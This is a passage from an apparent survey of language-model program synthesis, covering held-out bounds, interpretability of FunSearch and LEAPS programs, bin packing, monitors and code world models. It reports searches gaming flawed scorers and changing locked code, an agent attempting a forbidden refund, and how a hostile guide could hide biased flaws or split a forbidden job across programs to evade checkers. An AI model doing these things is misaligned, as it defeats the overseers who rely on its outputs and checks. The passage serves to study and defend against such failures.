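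With tools, LLM-PV scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. It did no better than chance on the SHA-256 task, because SHA-256 is a cryptographic function designed to scramble its input. A program that performs at chance will also score close to 50% on the held-out data, so users would not have been misled. On five ordinary data sets, such as census data used to predict income, LLM-PV was about as accurate as standard machine-learning methods. The researchers had disguised these data so that the model could not recognise them.

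Singhal and colleagues' own theorem covers the search as well as the final choice. If p is the probability that a proposal has a true error of at most ε₀, and k is at least ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p), then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned program's true error is at most

ε₀ + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / (2n)).

The factor of 2 appears because held-out data can make the best candidate look worse than it is and another look better than it is. For five candidates, 100 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.35, and the condition on k requires more than half of the model's proposals to be good. The theorem therefore guarantees little for the experiments. A program that makes no mistakes on the held-out data is guaranteed an error of at most ln(k/δ)/n, or 4.6% here. The 10,000 fresh examples provide stronger evidence than either bound.

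The tools do not weaken the guarantee. GPT-5 may have written and discarded dozens of programs before submitting each of its five candidates, but it tested them only on its own 100 examples. The discarded programs did not depend on the held-out data, so k is still 5.

### When scores feed back into the search

Many systems return each candidate's score to the guide to help it propose better candidates. The bound then no longer holds, because the later candidates depend on the held-out data.

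Suppose the answers are yes or no in equal proportion, and the guide has 100 held-out inputs but not their labels. It submits a program that answers yes to everything and receives a score. It then changes the answer for one input at a time and keeps each change that improves the score. After 101 submissions, its program answers all 100 inputs correctly, for a measured error of 0. The program still answers yes on any other input, so its true error is about 50%. The formula with k = 101 would have put the error below 21%. An evolutionary search that makes random changes and keeps the ones that score better can slowly do the same, without being designed to.

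A correct calculation has to count every program the guide could have proposed under any sequence of scores. With 100 held-out examples, a score can take 101 values, so the first score could lead to any of 101 second candidates, and the first two scores to any of 101² third candidates. Over ten rounds, this makes about 10^18 possible programs, and the formula gives a margin of 0.48, which is useless for yes-or-no answers. With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin is only 0.07 after ten rounds, but after a thousand rounds there is no guarantee. Telling the guide which examples it got wrong weakens the guarantee faster, because each reply can then take many more values. Using a second held-out set only once, after the search has ended, restores the original bound.

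### Changed inputs and rare failures

The bound also assumes that the program's inputs in use will be of the same kinds as those in the held-out data. Suppose the task is to find the parity of a bit string, and all the held-out examples are ten bits long. A program that reads only the first ten bits makes no mistakes on them, but on strings of 100 random bits it is right half the time. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the researchers gave the model only inputs of length 10, and for some tasks its programs were still perfect at length 100. The held-out data could not have guaranteed that, and the researchers established it by testing the programs on the longer inputs.

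A small error rate can also hide serious failures. If a program misbehaves on one input in a million, a set of 10,000 held-out examples has about a 1% chance of containing such an input. The bound is still correct, since the program's average error is tiny. But if a malicious guide chose that input, anyone who knows it can trigger the failure at will, however rare the input is in the test data. A proof that covers every input would exclude this kind of failure, provided the specification forbids it.

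### Errors in the scorer

All these calculations depend on the score measuring the right thing. If the scorer has an error, more data won't help, because the error affects every measurement. A search that receives feedback can then find and exploit the error.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that succeeded FunSearch, keeps a population of programs, and a language model repeatedly modifies the ones with the highest scores. Code supplied by the user runs and scores each new version. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. But the researchers also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

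Some such flaws came from checking a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a problem might require a function that is never negative, while the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) would pass because it is zero at each of these points, although it is negative everywhere in between. Other exploits took advantage of scorers that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

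Several other searches have found similar loopholes:

- *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that tracks progress in a step-by-step procedure from geometry. In the first few runs, the programs used information that revealed how much time had passed, such as a count of objects created so far. This kind of count changes as the procedure runs, whether or not it is making progress.
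- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, to find rules for which stored data a language model should keep when memory is short. The scorer did not check that programs kept only the permitted amount.
- In a later run of the same project, a program gained by changing code that was supposed to be locked. Markers in the file showed which part the search could change, but the software did not enforce them, and the default prompt did not mention them. The researchers discarded the program and reported an earlier one, which had left the locked code intact by accident.

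Readable code makes these exploits easier to recognise, but only if someone reads it. The search counts an exploit as a success. As *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains, a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of starting points, so the exploit spreads until the rest of the search is meaningless. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate AI agent inspect each candidate that passes and bars suspected exploits from serving as starting points. This limits the spread, but the inspector is also an opaque model, and its approval is not a guarantee in the way a valid proof is.

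*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes how code and mathematicians should divide the work. Once the checker is correct, the code that proposes solutions can use any method, from fixed patterns to random changes. The mathematicians are responsible for designing scores that reflect the mathematics they intend and for proving any general statement the results suggest.

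Georgiev and colleagues did this for *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. They looked for the smallest such sets in finite spaces with a prime number of points along each axis. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found new constructions that worked for many primes, but scoring finitely many cases could not show that they always would. Another AI system, Deep Think, proposed a proof and a formula for the size of the set, and the researchers checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned one of the proofs into Lean code that the proof checker accepted. That result no longer depends on AlphaEvolve, its scorer or the other two systems. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

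## What reading the chosen program reveals and what it leaves hidden

A proof or a held-out score covers only what somebody thought to specify or measure. People can look for other problems by reading the program, which they cannot usefully do with a neural network. A reader may want to know what the program does, why it works, and why the system chose it over the other programs that fit.

In the list task, a reader can tell from the text of MAXIMUM what the program does with any list. Explaining why it works also requires knowing what the user wanted. The text doesn't show why the system chose the program. A guide that had learned that users often want the largest element could have put MAXIMUM first, and so could a guide trained never to propose HEAD. Both systems return the same program, so a reader can't tell them apart by reading it. An odd program may raise suspicion, because some guides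 are more likely than others to write it, but testing that suspicion takes evidence from outside the program, such as a log of the search or more programs from the same guide.

### What researchers learned from FunSearch's code

The best-known claims for readable programs concern FunSearch, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search over programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) reports that the programs FunSearch finds "tend to be interpretable".

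In FunSearch, people write a scorer and all of a program except one function that makes the important decisions. FunSearch gives a language model two earlier versions of this function, the lower-scoring one first, and prompts it for a better one. It then scores the result and adds it to a pool, from which it draws mostly short, high-scoring functions for later prompts. A typical search takes about a million samples from the model. The fixed outer program and the preference for short functions help keep the results readable.

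One of FunSearch's successes was with *cap sets*, which are sets of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of them on a line. The largest known cap set with eight coordinates had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The function it evolved gives each point a priority, and the outer program adds points in that order, skipping any that would put three on a line. The researchers read the function and noticed that it compares coordinates in mirrored positions, counted from the two ends. They used this to write out the set by hand as four groups of 128 points.

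The researchers learned more from the related problem of combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a set for 12 coordinates, using code that treated the coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers checked the set and confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search much smaller and allowed it to reach 15 and 24 coordinates. The first set raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the later ones raised it to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the gain came after people had read the code.

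In this case the code partly explained why the program works, and the researchers could verify that explanation without trusting the language model. It is less certain why FunSearch arrived at a symmetric set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that symmetric solutions take less code to describe and that language models tend to write code like the human code they learned from. Both are plausible ideas about how the language model guided the search, but neither follows from the program's text.

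The claim of interpretability is also modest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the programs interpretable in comparison with a list of numbers, which is how most computer searches report a solution. A program of a few lines generates the set for 24 coordinates, which has 237,984 members, and almost any short program is easier to understand than a list that long.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can produce much larger programs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe how 11 mathematicians used it in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. A single experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and Bäuerle and colleagues saw little use in showing a person all of them. Their interface includes an AI assistant that helps users set up experiments, and they encourage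 it to write code that draws each program's result as a picture, so that users can understand a candidate without inspecting its code.

Even a mathematician who read the code might not learn much about the result. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object rather than construct it directly. The code of such a program shows how it searches, but not why the object it finds has the desired property. This matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because people can check the object itself.

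### Repairing programs by hand

Reading a program can also help people fix it. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) with LEAPS, a system that writes programs to control a simulated robot, Karel. The robot moves around a grid, picks up and puts down markers, and can detect nearby walls and markers.

The guide in LEAPS is a network trained on 35,000 random programs to represent each program as a point in a space where programs that behave alike are close together. For each task, LEAPS samples points from this space, turns them into programs, runs them, and moves towards the points whose programs earn the most reward.

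The researchers chose three tasks on which LEAPS had produced imperfect programs. They gave these programs to three people who could program but did not know Karel's language. Each person had 30 minutes per program. They first changed up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Original program | Three edits | Five edits |
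|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The average improvement was 97% with three edits and 125% with five, although FourCorner accounts for much of both figures. The original program for that task turned right more than twenty times in a row and placed a single marker. A reader can see immediately that most of these turns do nothing, because four right turns return the robot to its original direction. One participant added a loop that runs four times, each time moving the robot nine squares, placing a marker and turning right, and the new program earned the full reward.

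Three people are too few for a precise estimate, and the experiment didn't test reading alone, because the interface showed an animation of the robot and the reward for each edited version, so participants could also use trial and error. They had also already worked on each program with five edits before they tried it with three. Even so, nobody could repair a neural network in half an hour by changing three of its weights.

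Readable code can also show how a program will behave in untested situations. One LEAPS program for climbing a staircase has two loops that depend only on whether the robot is beside a wall or on a marker. It never refers to the grid's size, so a reader could expect it to work on a larger grid. When Trivedi and colleagues enlarged the grid to 100 by 100 for the staircase and maze tasks, the LEAPS programs still earned the full reward. On the maze task, the reward of a neural network given the same information as the programs fell from 1.00 to 0.04.

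None of this explains why LEAPS returned a program full of useless turns. The researchers plotted the search and found a possible reason, which someone who had only the program could not have known. A correct program for FourCorner lay far from where the search began in the network's space, and the search never settled.

### A rule that people can understand

The most detailed test of FunSearch's claim comes from Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez, who wrote *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. There are three standard rules:

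- *BestFit* puts the item in the fullest bin that has room for it.
- *FirstFit* uses the first bin that has room.
- *WorstFit* uses the emptiest.

FunSearch evolved a function that scores each bin, and each item goes into the bin with the highest score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the results with BestFit's on several data sets, measuring how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum that no online rule can generally reach.

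| Data | BestFit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Library, 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR-Library, 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

A separate team also found that FunSearch's rule beats BestFit on the OR-Library data (*Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, 2025).

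Herrmann and Pallez call the rule for the OR-Library data c12. Item sizes in that data are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and each bin holds 150. c12 is a list of if-statements about how much space the item would leave in the bin.

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

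A new bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units of space in it, which scores 0.99. A bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left is therefore never chosen. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the function can be removed without changing its behaviour. The rest is a simple rule that puts the item in the bin with the tightest fit if that would leave 7 units or less, and otherwise in the first bin that would have more than 21 left.

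Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and another has 100. BestFit chooses the first bin and leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because the smallest is 20. The evolved rule chooses the second bin, leaves 40, and keeps the first open for an item that fits it better. This explains why the rule works, but only to someone who knows that no item is smaller than 20, a fact that is not in the code.

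On sequences of 500 items, c12 used about 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit on average. On sequences of fewer than 90 items, BestFit did better on average, probably because a short sequence may end before items arrive that closely fit the bins c12 keeps open. FunSearch had evolved the rule on sequences of 120 items, so the scorer never tested it on these shorter ones. A reader can learn exactly what c12 does from its code, but not that it needs about 90 items to match BestFit.

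### A rule that people had to test like a black box

The second rule, c14, is for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which here is roughly bell-shaped with an average of about 40. Each bin holds 100. The rule is only a few lines long and does the following:

1. For each bin, it calculates (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³, where s is the size of the item, b is the free space in the bin, and c is the most free space in any bin.
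2. It makes the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
3. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

After the second step, the rule still makes sense. It uses a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one, and otherwise nearly always opens a new bin. The third step makes a bin's score depend on its neighbour, so putting the same three bins in a different order can change which one the rule chooses for an item of size 20.

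| Free space, in list order | Final scores | Bin chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 100 | −89, −158, 221 | The empty one (100 free) |
| 30, 60, 100 | −247, 158, 63 | The one with 60 free |

A reader can work out any single choice this way, but can't easily see what the rule does in general. Nothing about packing explains why the order of the bins should matter. Herrmann and Pallez therefore ran c14 alongside WorstFit on 50,000 items and compared their decisions. When both rules used a partly filled bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used a partly filled one, typically when the item would have left less than about 20 units of space in the partly filled bin.

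Herrmann and Pallez arrived at an approximate description after several rounds of such experiments. The rule fills a bin exactly if it can, otherwise uses the emptiest bin that would have more than about 20 units left, and otherwise opens a new one. This is close to the strategy of c12, and it probably works for the same reason, since only about 8% of the items are smaller than 20. But the number 20 does not appear in the code, and even this description differs noticeably from what c14 does. They conclude that they had to study c14 as they would a black box.

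Explanations inside a program can mislead the reader. Herrmann and Pallez also examined a rule from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, in which a language model develops ideas in ordinary language along with the code. In their listing, a comment describes one line as a term "to penalize large bins". But the line adds 0.5 to the score of a bin whose free space is more than four times the item's size, which makes the rule more likely to choose that bin.

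### The simpler alternative and the case for FunSearch

Once they understood the common strategy, Herrmann and Pallez wrote it as a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If some bin would have at most a units left, use the one with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, apply FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit to the bins that would have at least about b units left.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried many values of a and b for each type of data and kept the best. The last two columns show how much the resulting rule improved on the alternatives.

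| Item sizes | Rule in step 2 | a | b | Improvement on FunSearch's rule | Improvement on BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% | 2.71% |
| Weibull | WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% | 3.39% |

The thresholds were chosen because they did best, so a margin of 0.12% means little. It matters more that a rule anyone can understand does at least as well as c14, so c14's obscurity did not give it better performance. Finding the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. The simple rule also has a weakness that is easy to find by reading it. If every item is smaller than b, the rule may leave almost b units empty in each bin and use up to c/(c − b) times the minimum number of bins, where c is now the capacity. For the Weibull thresholds, that is up to about 27% more bins than the minimum.

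FunSearch's rules do much worse on data unlike their training data. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. BestFit came first overall. A rule with the same code as c12 came second, although it was not the sole winner on any collection. A rule with the same code as c14 had the worst average on every collection and won only one problem.

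A reader of c12 could have predicted part of this. Its thresholds are fixed numbers, so if a bin holds 10,000 units, nearly every placement leaves more than 21 units free and the rule behaves almost like FirstFit. The code of c14 contains no comparable clue.

Parts of the original paper can be used to defend FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several of the evolved rules use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. Herrmann and Pallez confirmed this and made it more precise. They also acknowledge that their work resembles the process the FunSearch team had proposed, in which the system produces a solution and researchers examine it. They add that knowing a rule better than BestFit existed may have helped them.

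This is a good defence of FunSearch as a source of clues, but a weaker defence of its programs as explanations. For cap sets, a program is easier to understand than the list of points it replaces. In bin packing, FunSearch's rules replace BestFit, which takes one sentence to describe. By that standard, c12 is reasonably clear and c14 is not. The programs are still easier to deploy than a neural network, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue, and people can run the same experiments on them as often as they like.

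### Reviewing code from a faulty or hostile guide

In the examples so far, nobody had a reason to hide anything in the code. The people who repaired the LEAPS programs also knew there was something to fix, and they could tell from the reward when they had succeeded. A reviewer looking for a flaw in code that passes every test has neither advantage. If two specialists could not see the general behaviour of c14 by reading a few lines, an ordinary reviewer could easily miss a flaw in several thousand lines, whether the guide produced it by accident or because somebody had trained it to.

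People and tests already miss ordinary mistakes and unrequested changes. Most participants in Zhang, Zhai and colleagues' user study missed the switched services, and about a third of the Opus 4.8 fixes that passed their original tests failed extra ones. Neither study involved a hostile guide, and a deliberately hidden flaw is unlikely to be easier to find.

The number of flaws can also depend on the context in which a model writes code. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues found that social bias in generated code changed with the temperature setting and with a request for fairness. These effects appear to be unintended, but they show that an audit in one setting may reveal little about another, even when the model and the task stay the same. A hostile guide could make flaws depend on who the customer is or what the program is for.

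### Patterns that no single program contains

Suppose a guide writes programs with a serious flaw 5% of the time for most customers, but 10% of the time for customers in one region. A reviewer reads one program for a customer in that region and finds a serious flaw. An unbiased guide would also have produced a flaw in 5% of such programs, possibly the same one, so the discovery only doubles the odds that the guide is biased. If the reviewer had thought there was a 1% chance of bias, it is now about 2%. Finding no flaw would have lowered the odds by only about 5%.

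The bias is a difference between two rates, so detecting it takes many programs from both groups. If the rates are p and q, the number needed from each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 430 programs per group, even if reviewers recognise every flaw. An auditor who doesn't know that region is the relevant factor also has to test others, such as industry, language and time of day. Testing 100 factors requires a stricter threshold to avoid too many false alarms, which raises n to about 1,000.

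Careful reviewing can make the pattern harder to find. Suppose reviewers catch and correct 80% of the flaws in both groups, but keep no record of them. The rates in the finished software fall to 1% and 2%. Customers in the region are still twice as likely as everyone else to get a flawed program, but an auditor who has only the finished software would need about 2,300 programs from each group to detect the difference.

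Sometimes none of the programs has a flaw. One program that uses Google's speech recognition is unremarkable, and Zhang and colleagues could see the preference they measured only by counting many programs. In the list task, a guide could return MAXIMUM to one company and HEAD to another, although both had given the same two examples. Each program is a single readable function that passes the checker. The rule that decides which company gets which program is in the guide, and neither company could discover it by reading its own program.

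## Systems that write a new program for each task

A company that receives MAXIMUM can review it, install it and run it without the guide. The program will return the largest element of every list, whatever the guide learned in training. If the system instead writes a new program for each list, it may produce MAXIMUM for one list and HEAD for the next, and the company's review of MAXIMUM doesn't cover HEAD.

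### Frozen and repeated synthesis

*Compiled AI* (2026) defines a frozen design for office workflows. A language model runs once, to write the program. The program must pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before deployment, and then fixed code controls the workflow. Freezing the program also saves money by reducing token use. Writing it takes 9,600 tokens, about as many as a model would use to handle 17 transactions directly. Over 1,000 transactions, using a model for each one would take 57 times as many tokens as the frozen design.

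After a frozen program is deployed, the guide can no longer change it. Any flaw the guide introduced remains, but people can search that one text for as long as they like. In a system that writes a new program for each task, the guide is part of the running system. If the system writes thousands of programs a day, nobody can read them all before they run. A new version of the language model can also change the programs, even if the specification and the checker stay the same.

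*Auto* (2026) describes an intermediate design. Its example is an agent that sorts support tickets and makes the same decision thousands of times a day. The system compiles the agent's routine behaviour into a fixed artifact, and a statistical guard in front of the artifact sends unfamiliar inputs back to the agent. The system then adds what the agent did to the next version of the artifact. The guide therefore acts directly only on unusual inputs, which earlier tests are least likely to have covered. Each new version also needs a new review.

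A frozen program may still call a neural network while it runs. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains the decisions of such systems by working backwards. In one example, a network reads the handwritten binary numbers 000 and 101 digit by digit, and a written rule determines whether the first number is greater. Because the leading digits are 0 and 1, the first number is smaller whatever the other digits are, so only the network's reading of those two digits needs explaining. This method works because the network does small, separate jobs, unlike a language model that writes a whole program.

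### A formula for effective behaviour

Suppose a system draws programs from the guide until one fits, then runs it. Let F be the set of fitting programs and q(p) the guide's probability for program p. Programs that fail only cause delay, so the system returns a fitting program p with probability q(p) divided by the total for all of F. The probability that the whole system gives output a on input x is then

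P(a | x) = Σ_{p ∈ F, p(x) = a} q(p) / Σ_{p ∈ F} q(p).

The upper sum covers only the fitting programs that return a on x. With the guide from the sampling example, the lower sum is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.91.

| Input | Outputs and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| [5, 9] | 9 (66%), 5 (33%), 2 (1%) |
| [9, 5] | 9 (99%), 2 (1%) |
| [7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 7 (100%) |

MAXIMUM and HEAD return the same value on [9, 5], so their probabilities add. On the last list, all three programs return the same value, so the guide has no influence on the output.

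A frozen system makes the same draw, but only once. If the user wanted the largest element, either design has a 34% chance of answering [5, 9] incorrectly. If the frozen program is HEAD, it is wrong on [5, 9] every time, so a single test exposes the error. A system that writes a new program each time passes that test about two times in three and still gets a third of later cases wrong. Rare outputs are harder to catch. The output 2 has a 33% chance of never appearing in 100 runs on [5, 9], but it will appear about 110 times in 10,000 runs.

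The same arithmetic applies to rare harm. Suppose the guide gives 0.1% of its probability for fitting programs to ones that delete important data. If a company has the system write one program and keeps using it, the chance that the program is bad is 1 in 1,000, and reviewers can look for the problem. If the company has the system write 1,000 programs instead, the chance of running at least one bad one rises to 63%.

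Reading one program does not reveal these probabilities. They may also change from one input to the next, although the formula assumes they do not. In repeated synthesis, the guide may receive the input before it writes the program, so q can depend on x. A guide could write HEAD for lists that begin with an even number and MAXIMUM for the rest, just as it could give the two programs to different companies. This removes much of the protection that a narrow language gives. A choice among three fitting programs conveys at most 1.6 bits about the guide in a frozen system, but up to 1,585 bits when the guide chooses again for each of 1,000 tasks.

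Language models vary a good deal between runs. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) repeated the same requests for 829 programming problems. For 76% of the tasks in one benchmark and about half in two others, the programs had no test output in common. Many of the programs were wrong, so these figures don't measure variation among programs that fit the task. The model is also old.

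*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) found steadier results when GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements. GPT-5's success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs, although the test cases could differ. The paper notes that even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical output, because of how the hardware schedules calculations, and that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. The average success rate can therefore be stable even when the programs differ from run to run. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which examines the security of generated C++ code, collects three programs per model and task because a single program may misrepresent how secure the model's code usually is.

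### Agents that act by writing code

Some agents act by writing programs. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), most deployed agents still request one tool at a time in JSON, a text format for structured data. In 2024, the CodeAct system had its model write code instead and did better on tasks that needed several tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces the idea to earlier systems that used Python for arithmetic, and reports that Anthropic and Cloudflare have since described versions that save many tokens.

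Code is more flexible than a list of tool calls. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that writes one program for each task on a website. An earlier version wrote a JSON plan that listed every call in order, with its arguments. Switching to programs raised the agent's utility score by 28.0 percentage points on a shop's administration site and 22.2 on the shop itself, but by only 1.9 on a third site, where the plans already worked well. The shopping tasks often required going through many pages of results, then filtering or ranking them.

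This flexibility makes review harder. A fixed plan lists the calls in advance, but in a program with a loop, the number of calls and their arguments may depend on data the program gets from the website as it runs. Reviewers can at least read a program for the whole task before the first action. If an agent writes a few lines, looks at the result and then writes a few more, they can't read the complete program until the agent has finished.

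### Permitted actions with a forbidden combination

Suppose an office assistant writes a new program for each request, and the company forbids sending customer data outside. One program reads the customer file and puts a summary in a shared folder. The checker accepts it because it sends nothing outside. Another program emails the contents of the shared folder to a supplier. The checker also accepts this program, because it never opens the customer file. If the summary program runs first, the two programs together leak customer data. A valid proof that each program obeys its own rule would not prevent the leak.

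Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, give a similar example with a confidential file, a summary and an email. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with three capabilities. If a forbidden result requires both u₁ and u₂, a component with only one of them cannot reach it, but two components can reach it together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use included a step that depended on several earlier results at once. Such dependencies are therefore common, but most need not be dangerous.

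Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested how well different monitors detect these leaks. They ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and kept 72 runs for testing. A language model that judged each action separately detected 52.6% of the runs with a violation and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. Their own monitor keeps a record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. This monitor detected 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%.

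The comparison favours their monitor, because the violation labels came mostly from rules about the same three quantities. The labels also ignored the emails' contents, so some supposed leaks may have been harmless. The experiment is better evidence that keeping a history helps than of exactly how much it helps.

A guide could deliberately exploit the same gap to evade a checker by splitting a forbidden job across several programs, each of which a reviewer would approve.

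### Rules enforced at every step

Some guarantees carry over from one program to the next. An *invariant* is a statement that stays true throughout a system's operation. If the statement is true at the start, and the checker allows only actions that keep it true, then it will be true after any number of actions. This reasoning does not depend on the guide, so the guarantee holds whichever programs the guide writes.

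In the office example, the invariant could be that no message has left the company since a program read the customer file. The checker has to record that the summary program read the file and then block the email program, which it could not do from the email program's text alone. The rule is crude because it blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones. A finer rule would have to track which data came from the customer file.

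*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind, Agent-C. Developers write rules about the order of actions. For example, an agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of the agent's actions, and an automatic solver checks whether the longer record still obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to propose something else.

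The researchers tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one test, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions forbade it.

| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with it | Tasks completed within the rules, without | With |
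|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% follows from the design, provided the rules match what the company meant and the records they refer to are accurate. The slight increase in completed tasks is more informative, since strict rules could easily have stopped the agents from finishing. The same method would work for agents that write programs if the programs could affect the outside world only through calls that the monitor can block.

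Even a perfect monitor of this kind can enforce only rules that are broken at a definite point in a single run. It can stop an agent from sending a file, but can't make the agent eventually answer every customer. It also can't enforce a rule about how often something happens across many runs, such as one that customers in one region receive no more flawed programs than anyone else, because no single action breaks that rule. Checks on individual runs therefore can't cover large parts of a system's effective behaviour.

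### Programs that simulate their environment

In another intermediate design, a language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and a conventional search algorithm uses the program to plan. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this as separating the model's job of writing the code from the code's job of simulating the world.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write programs for ten board and card games, four of which they had invented. The model receives a game's rules and records of some games played at random, then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, apply a move and recognise the end of the game. The system turns the recorded moves into tests and returns errors to the model until the program passes every test or the budget runs out. During play, the program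 stays fixed while a search uses it to try out sequences of moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games.

The model's influence ends before play begins, although each new game needs a new program. The model also writes functions that estimate how good a position is. The researchers have no correct answers to test these functions against, so they choose among them by tournament.

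A program can pass all the tests for its predictions and still be bad for planning. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tiebreak to a small board game. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. If the program omits the tiebreak and the tests come from N random games, the probability that none of them exposes the omission is

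(1 − 0.025)^N,

which is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. A program without the tiebreak was right about at least 98% of the positions that the search visited. An agent built by hand to play the same way won only 40.4% of its games against a correct program, compared with 49.5% for the correct program against itself.

More examples did not fix the problem in his experiments. The language models correctly coded the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one from recorded games. He designed the game to show the effect, and he found no such gap on small games with complete rules. The result still exposes a weakness in testing programs on random data before a planner uses them. The planner chooses which situations arise, so the programs receive different inputs from those in the tests.

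Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, have the agent revise its program as it acts. They tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. The agent works as follows:

1. The language model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action.
2. Software replays the recorded history through the program and reports every wrong prediction.
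3. A search inside the program looks for actions that reach a target the model has set.
4. Software carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

The benchmark scores an agent on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with first-time human players. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in an ordinary coding environment. To find out which parts of Schema mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

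| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

Removing the stop did the most damage. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It continued for 42 actions after its program's first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

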